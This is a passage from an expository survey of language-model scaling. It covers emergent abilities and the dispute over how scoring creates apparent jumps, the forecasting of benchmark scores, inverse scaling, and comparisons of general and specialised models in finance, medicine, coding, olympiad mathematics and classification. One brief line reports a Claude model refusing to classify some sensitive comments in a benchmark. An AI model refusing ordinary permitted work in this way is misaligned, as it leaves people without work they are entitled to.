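| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

The six smallest models cover a 50-fold range of sizes, and none of them got 1% of the three-digit additions right. Anyone extending that trend would have expected at most a few per cent from the largest model, which got 80%. That model also got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions and 94.2% of three-digit ones right, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones.

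Memorisation can't explain much of GPT-3's arithmetic ability. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model also made mistakes such as not carrying a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

The jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters may look sharper than it was. OpenAI trained no models between those sizes, and two-digit addition had already started to improve at 13 billion. The long fifty-example prompt also seems to have held the smaller models back. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit additions right with one example, but 55.5% with fifty. On three-digit additions, it scored 15.4% with one example and 8.4% with fifty.

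GPT-3's tokenizer is another possible cause. It often packs several digits into one token, so the model has to learn which digits a token stands for before it can add them. Once it has learned this, addition is fairly easy. If this explanation is right, a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits should let smaller models learn to add and should make the curve smoother.

### Emergent abilities

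Arithmetic became a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph of scores against training compute, scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold, then rise well above that level.

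The paper collects dozens of cases from earlier research. These are some of them, with the smallest model that showed the ability:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
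| Answering truthfully where people often go wrong (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from a "scratchpad" when adding eight-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

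LaMDA is a family of Google language models. The last two rows are about methods, which count as emergent if they help larger models but not small ones. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include written reasoning, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. A scratchpad is similar, except that developers fine-tune the model to write the steps. The scratchpad began to help at only 40 million parameters, so an emergent ability doesn't always need a model that is large by today's standards.

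WiC is the most instructive case, because Brown and colleagues had suggested remedying GPT-3's failure on it with a different design, a model that reads in both directions. PaLM reads in only one direction. Like GPT-3, its 62-billion-parameter version did no better than guessing, but its 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

The thresholds in the table depend on how the models were built and trained, so later models can gain the same ability at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters scored close to random guessing, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better with less training compute. They suggest that PaLM may have had better data, with more code and more languages, and mention that its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Instruction tuning first worked only on models with at least 68 billion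 parameters, but other researchers soon got it to work on one with 11 billion.

Emergence also matters for safety. If abilities can appear without warning, a developer might train a model with a dangerous ability and have no reason to test for that ability. Wei and colleagues discuss this possibility as "emergent risks".

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model may improve gradually at predicting each token, but a score that gives credit only for a fully correct answer stays low until the model gets nearly every token right.

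Suppose an answer is several tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p multiplied by itself L times:

| Chance of getting one token right | Five tokens all right | Ten tokens all right | Average errors in ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
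| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of getting ten tokens right in a row rises from 11% to 60%. The earlier rise from 50% to 80% is twice as large but increases that chance by only 11 percentage points. The last column gives partial credit, and its values fall steadily from top to bottom.

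Small test sets make the effect stronger. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it will seem to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When they instead counted how many tokens had to be changed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the small models did better than chance on exact match.

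Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. The LaMDA models' jumps in performance on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where none had been reported, by choosing a suitable metric.

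The argument about exact match is convincing and clearly applies to arithmetic. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers had access to only four GPT-3 models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their data can't show how performance changed in that range, whichever score is used. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the two scoring methods are in BIG-Bench, since methods used on most tasks would account for most of the jumps anyway.

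GPT-3's results on three-digit sums give a rough idea of how much of the rise is due to scoring. The three largest models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%. If a sum takes three independent digits, these scores imply per-digit accuracies of about 21%, 44% and 93%. The same calculation gives about 20% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Per-digit accuracy rises much less dramatically, but it still hardly improves between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and then improves quickly. The calculation is crude, because the digits aren't independent and GPT-3 doesn't process them one at a time, but it suggests that scoring explains a large part of the rise but not all of it.

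### What the scoring argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues considered a version of this argument a year earlier. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that scored close to random. But they thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

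Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. If the right option's probability rises from 24% to 27% and the most likely wrong option's falls from 28% to 26%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. But different questions should switch from wrong to right at different model sizes, so the average over thousands of questions should still rise gradually. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why the score on a whole test would stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise.

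The best evidence for such a pattern comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compares models by loss instead of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, even if one model was twenty times the size of the other. On eight benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

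Training length mattered as well as size. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to chance on these four benchmarks. A model of the same size could pass the threshold if it was trained on enough additional text.

To answer the scoring objection, the researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the right option on MMLU and C-Eval. This measure can show gradual improvement, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. They did not repeat the check on the word problems, where answers are open-ended and exact-match scoring is more likely to distort the result.

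The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer's team would expect. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. Suppose a model answers four-way questions by giving 100% probability to a random option. It is wrong three times out of four, and its average Brier score is 1.5, where 0 is perfect. If it learns to give each option 25% instead, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have come from less confident guessing.

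Du's results support emergence in a limited sense. Scores on some tasks begin to rise only after a threshold, so nobody can predict the later trend from the flat part. But the scores then climbed gradually, which is less alarming than a sudden jump. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these researchers' training text and tokenizer. They had to train models that passed it to find it, so it can't be used to predict the threshold for a task that no model can do yet.

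Some tasks have a threshold that no change of scoring could remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer's team, but it doesn't show that having too few layers caused the jumps in GPT-3, which had 96 layers.

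One can accept Schaeffer's argument and still think sudden jumps matter in practice, because people usually need the whole answer. A total with four of its five digits right is no use to a shopkeeper, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a model goes from completing 11% of such tasks to 60%, its usefulness has changed suddenly, even if its per-token accuracy has improved smoothly. For a dangerous task with many steps, the important change comes when a model can first reliably complete all of them.

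The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a developer who tracks the right measure can often predict improvement. They don't show that developers know which measure to track for every ability, or at what level of that measure the ability becomes useful. Quanta Magazine reported other scientists as saying that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes such abilities as hard to predict from smaller models.

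### From loss to task scores

Forecasters have tried to predict scores anyway. A common method combines a scaling law with a second fitted curve:

1. Take several existing models and record each one's loss and its score on the benchmark.
2. Rescale the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means the best possible result. On four-way multiple choice, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5.
3. Fit a curve relating score to loss. Forecasters often use an S-shape, because scores start near guessing and have to level off near the maximum.
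4. Use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a future model from its size, data or compute.
5. Read the predicted score from the curve.

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* compared benchmark scores with loss across the eight GPT-3 models. It grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, most of which improved at similar rates as the loss fell, although the tasks were very different. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and the sentence-comparison test ANLI, where scores stayed flat for a long time and then started to rise.

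Finnveden thought arithmetic and unscrambling behaved this way because they are narrow, so a model that learns the procedure can apply it to almost every question. ANLI contains only questions that fooled earlier models, and GPT-3 had barely started to improve on it. Finnveden sensibly didn't fit an S-curve to ANLI, so his method gave no forecast for the benchmark where scale had helped least so far.

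S-curves are also hard to extend because the early part looks much the same whether the curve will level off soon or keep climbing. Finnveden notes that the turning point can't be identified in noisy data until many models have passed it, so he also fitted straight lines. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and guessed that the S-curves would more often be too pessimistic.

In 2023, GPT-4's average score on four of the same benchmarks was almost exactly what a curve fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM predicted. It did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on Winogrande and DROP, and about as predicted on HellaSwag. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because scores on several of these benchmarks were close to the maximum and the prediction relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI hadn't published.

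Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) compared models of 36 sizes, covering five orders of magnitude in compute, and found that overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve. This is compatible with emergence, because if many tasks each improve suddenly but at different model sizes, their average will rise gradually. A developer could therefore predict the average accurately without knowing which task will improve next.

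OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a benchmark of short programming problems before it had finished training the model. A model solves a problem if its program passes a set of tests. OpenAI measured how often much smaller models passed, fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, and extended it to GPT-4's compute. Taking logarithms deals with part of the problem Schaeffer raised, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. The prediction was accurate but covered only a subset of the problems. The method also required smaller models that could occasionally solve them, so it would not have worked for an ability that those models lacked entirely.

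Few researchers can afford to train a whole family of models for such a forecast. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed observational scaling laws, which use models that other developers have already released. This provides many more data points at little cost, but the models differ in much more than compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding that training a model on a benchmark's type of task can make scores look more predictable while mixing in the effects of its release date. For example, if newer models are trained more on such tasks than older ones, a forecaster could mistake gains from that training for gains from compute.

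Attempts to predict individual task scores have had mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. But it also describes predictions of task scores as substantially noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss, citing Lourie and colleagues (2025) and two other papers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists methods that predict scores from compute, pretraining loss and the probability of the correct answer, and concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge. One major obstacle is that tasks improve in so many different ways that no single type of curve fits them all.

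Two models with the same loss can have different abilities if they learned from different text, which makes abilities harder to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that when the mix of pretraining data stays the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their size, amount of data or architecture differs. This extends Du's result to changes of architecture. But developers often change the data mix. Further training, such as instruction tuning, can also greatly change a model's scores without any change in its pretraining compute. So a forecast that uses loss alone works best for a developer who plans to repeat an existing training recipe at a larger size.

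### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at a task. Researchers call this inverse scaling when it happens as models grow.

TruthfulQA is the best-known example of larger models doing worse. It asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common myth or misunderstanding. As the GPT-3 models got larger, they became more likely to repeat these mistakes. This makes sense for systems trained to predict what people write, since a larger model may have learned a myth that a smaller one has not.

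Extending the GPT-3 trend would have led to the prediction that larger models would keep getting less truthful, but the Gopher models did not follow it. On a multiple-choice version of the test, small Gopher models did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the model families and test formats differed and the benchmark's questions had been chosen specifically to mislead GPT-3.

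Wei and colleagues mention other undesirable trends. Larger models were more likely to memorise passages from their training data. They could also produce more toxic text, although putting examples of helpful and harmless behaviour in the prompt reduced the toxicity. Bias could increase with size on ambiguous questions in one test of social bias. Larger models did better on another test, about the gender of people in various occupations.

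A small dip in scores is weak evidence of inverse scaling. On the pronoun task in SuperGLUE, GPT-3's score with examples in its prompt fell from 60.6% at 350 million parameters to 49.0% at 1.3 billion, then rose to 75.0% at 13 billion. The development set has only about 100 questions, so the fall of 12 answers could easily be due to chance. TruthfulQA provides stronger evidence because there is a plausible reason for larger models to do worse on it.

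### The record of human forecasts

Forecasting what AI will be able to do by a certain date is harder than predicting a benchmark score from compute. The forecaster also has to guess how much compute developers will use, which new training methods they will invent, and how hard they will work on each benchmark.

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group started a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters took part, with prizes of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt reviewed the first year in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

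| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given a probability distribution for each score, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails. The contest's software limited how wide some distributions could be, but this doesn't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast without this limit. The group gave the MATH score only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50% even by 2026.

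Steinhardt had been surprised when the contest's forecasters predicted more than 50% for 2025, since the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded predictions to check. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models.

The miss looked somewhat worse because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed. A change of method probably contributed too. One commenter recalled that the only results available in mid-2021 came from models that did not write out their reasoning or compare several attempts at a problem. Forecasters who extended those results were predicting the progress of a method that others were about to replace. They overestimated progress on adversarial images, so they weren't too cautious about everything.

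Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, made around the end of 2024. These are the median forecasts for the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
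| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest error was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. Some had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on this test of hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some had expected scores to approach the maximum quickly once they started to rise.

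Forecasters also underestimated some effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI found that forecasters had especially underestimated how much models could help non-experts. However, they overestimated public concern about technology.

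Half of this group expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so their median can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general. Their benchmark forecasts were still clearly better than those in the 2021 contest, though they too were more often too low than too high.

Predictions for 2026 cannot be fully scored until the year ends. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January predictions five months before they were due. One was about the longest software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and during the year came to believe this was wrong too, although on closer inspection the result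 was more ambiguous.

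## 2023 to 2026: general models against specialised systems in finance, medicine, code and mathematics

In 2020, GPT-3 scored below specialised systems on most benchmarks. Its successor, GPT-4, beat them on nearly every benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares its scores with the best earlier results by any method, including training on the benchmark itself. GPT-4 was given 3 to 25 examples in its prompt, except on HumanEval, where it was given none.

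| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best earlier score | System that held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 75.2 | PaLM after instruction tuning on many tasks |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 95.3 | 85.6 | Fine-tuned model |
| ARC, challenge set (school science) | 96.3 | 86.5 | Fine-tuned mixture-of-experts model |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5 | 85.1 | PaLM, with examples in its prompt |
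| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 67.0 | 65.8 | GPT-3.5 with software that picks among its programs |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 80.9 | 88.4 | Fine-tuned model adapted for numbers |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 92.0 | 87.3 | Chinchilla, fine-tuned, with a second model ranking its answers |

In OpenAI's table, GPT-4 lost only on DROP, but some of its wins are weak evidence that general models beat specialised systems. The best earlier results listed for MMLU and Winogrande came from general models, and the one for HumanEval came from a general model with extra software. For Winogrande, the table omits a stronger result. Hoffmann and colleagues had listed a fine-tuned system at 91.3% a year earlier, almost four points above GPT-4. OpenAI had also included part of the GSM8K benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data.

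On the ARC challenge set, GPT-3 scored 27 points below the best specialised system, while GPT-4 later scored 10 points above a stronger specialised system. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't work out how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Finance

In the same month as GPT-4, the financial-data company Bloomberg introduced a model that it had specialised through its pretraining data. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 569 billion tokens. They chose this balance of model size and training data partly from Hoffmann's results. About 51% of the text was financial. Most of that came from websites Bloomberg picked for their financial content, and the rest from news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own journalism. The other 49% was the kind of text that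 general models train on.

By the usual rule, training took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a little over half of GPT-3's training compute. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates the cost at $2.67 million.

BloombergGPT did much better on financial tasks than the general models that Bloomberg compared it with, even one with 176 billion parameters. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, then compared it with GPT-4, and compared both with smaller models trained on each task. These are GPT-4's best results, with accuracy for the two calculation tasks and F1 for the others:

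| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a company in news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment towards a share in tweets | 72.1 | not tested | 72.0 |
| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
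| Calculations from financial reports | 78.0 | not tested | 68.9 |
| Calculations over several questions in a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks both were tested on. The exception was named-entity recognition (finding names in text). Financial pretraining probably doesn't explain BloombergGPT's result there, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0 on the same test. The test also has only 98 samples.

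The models trained on a single task did better against GPT-4, roughly tying with it on sentiment and beating it by 9 to 26 points on headlines, names and relations. GPT-4 beat them on both calculation tasks, and writing out its reasoning raised its score on the first from 70 to 78. Human experts scored about 90 on both.

The winning system for names was a conditional random field rather than a neural language model. This older statistical method labels each word partly according to the labels of its neighbours. It depended heavily on training data similar to the test material, scoring 82.7 after training on financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4, with 20 examples in its prompt, scored between the two.

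These results suggest that a company that spends millions on a specialised model may soon find that a general one does most of the same work better. They don't show that financial text was a bad choice for BloombergGPT, because GPT-4 was a stronger model overall and nobody trained a version of BloombergGPT on general text alone for comparison. Wu and colleagues also tested their model on private Bloomberg benchmarks that they considered closest to its intended use, and Li and colleagues had no access to those.

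### Medicine

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, a finished general model, for medicine, which was cheaper than training a medical model from scratch. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 67.2% for the first Med-PaLM. Some of that gain came from the better base model and an elaborate prompting method.

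Microsoft researchers tried to beat this score using GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe their procedure, Medprompt:

1. GPT-4 writes out reasoning for questions in the benchmark's training set, whose correct answers are known.
2. For each test question, software finds the training questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning and the answers.
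3. GPT-4 answers the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most frequent answer counts. The shuffling matters because a model may favour an option for its position in the list.

With the Medprompt prompting method, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, about nine points more than with a simple prompt, and made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It also set records on the other eight medical datasets in the study. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up, reports that choosing similar examples, writing out reasoning and combining several answers each improved the score significantly. To check that they weren't tuning the method to the test, the Medprompt researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part than on the rest.

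Medprompt is not specific to medicine, and Nori and colleagues also used it for exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering. But it needs a collection of solved questions much like those in the test. GPT-4 was therefore using specialised data without being trained on it, and a hospital with no such collection could not get the full benefit.

The comparison also does not show whether medical fine-tuning helps, since a fine-tuned GPT-4 might have scored higher still. It covers only multiple-choice questions, but Google had asked doctors to compare written answers to 1,066 questions from the public. The doctors preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by other doctors on eight of nine criteria.

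By 2026, researchers were testing models on questions that doctors ask at work. For *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of 219 meetings at which specialists discussed how to treat cancer patients. They gave each model a case summary and the slides from the meeting, then asked it the questions the specialists had asked one another. Another AI model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer matched the specialist's. The best of nine openly available models, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 3.43. Three of the four medical models had the three lowest scores.

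A dedicated clinical tool did much better in another study. OpenEvidence is a language model for doctors that draws on medical literature and cites its sources. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which. The general models could search the web. These figures are the percentage of comparisons that each system won, minus the percentage it lost:

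| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's biggest lead was 38.8 points, for source quality. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because it wrote shorter answers, which doctors tended to rate as less accurate and less complete.

This result warrants caution. Doctors had originally typed the questions into OpenEvidence, and the company ran the survey, although independent researchers planned the analysis in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the survey. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, OpenEvidence's accuracy figure fell to 14.1, which was still the best.

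A study from the hospital system NYU Langone had just reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded the study's retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, while the lead researcher stood by the work. Feng and colleagues point out that the study used 12 doctors from one institution and took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of tool, so both results could be right. Adam Rodman, a doctor Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

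Neither study measured whether patients did better. Both kinds of written-answer tool have weaker evidence on patient outcomes than the specialised system for breast cancer screening, which researchers have tested in a large randomised trial.

### Programming contests

A developer can also specialise a system through the software around the model, and OpenAI has tested the value of doing so. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of its models. The first, o1, is a general model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained o1 further on coding problems and called the result o1-ioi. It then added a strategy that people had designed for the contest:

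1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score each group, using the contest's public tests, the model-written tests and a separately trained scoring function.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

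The third model, o3, had more reinforcement learning than o1 but no strategy of this kind. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 problems afterwards. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1,807 | 156 |
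| o1-ioi, with the strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. The hand-made strategy clearly helped o1-ioi, adding more to its Codeforces rating than the extra training on code did. But o3 didn't use it and did far better. OpenAI found that o3 had learned some similar tricks by itself. When it couldn't easily check a solution, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' answers on small cases.

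This illustrates Sutton's argument that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computation grows, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Compared with o1-ioi, o3 had more training and newer data. OpenAI also didn't report o3's score with the contest strategy added, although the strategy might have raised it further. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 programs, it scored 362.14, so it could already write programs good enough for a gold medal and mainly failed to select them.

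Hand-made strategies remain useful to people who don't have the strongest model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. It groups programs by their behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. With it, gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general model, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems.

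### The Mathematical Olympiad

AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad changed in a similar way between 2024 and 2025. In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and was trained by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the proofs that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

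In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit.

The seven-point difference is limited evidence of progress, because the problems change every year and each is worth seven points. Gemini's ability to work without the translators and the extra days is clearer progress. But this version of Gemini was less general than the one most people use, because Google had given it further training on proofs and problem-solving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

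AlphaProof's method also makes proofs easier to check, which a score doesn't measure. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to search it for a subtle mistake, whereas experts had to read and mark the English proofs. By 2026, developers whose general models solved open research problems often had those proofs checked in Lean too.

### Small models trained to sort text

Specialised systems have held up best against general models at sorting texts into categories. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on tasks that included recognising emotions and identifying the positions of political parties. The small models did better on every task.

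A fine-tuned older model can still beat newer general models. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a Reddit comment spread a false or misleading claim, corrected it or did neither, using 900 comments about three such claims. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, scored 0.62 out of 1 after fine-tuning on part of the data. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.50. The difference was largest for comments that spread the claim, often through sarcasm or emotion without stating it. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Haiku when the category names were generic, partly because it refused to classify some sensitive comments.

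In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), small fine-tuned models also beat prompted models 100 to 6,000 times their size at a political science classification task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, identifying how two things named in a text are connected. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.82 across seven datasets, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

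The pattern has exceptions. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) finds that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one at judging sentiment, but fine-tuned models did better than most prompted models at identifying a text's genre or topic. Almost everyone agrees on what a positive review is, while "genre" depends on a particular research team's definitions.

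The broadest and most recent test supports this explanation. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 papers published from 2024 to 2026 and replaced each paper's system with Jev, a general model that answers a question by giving a probability for each option. They gave Jev the paper's own definitions but no labelled examples, and kept the paper's test questions and scoring. These are some of the 46 results:

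| Task | Jev | The paper's system |
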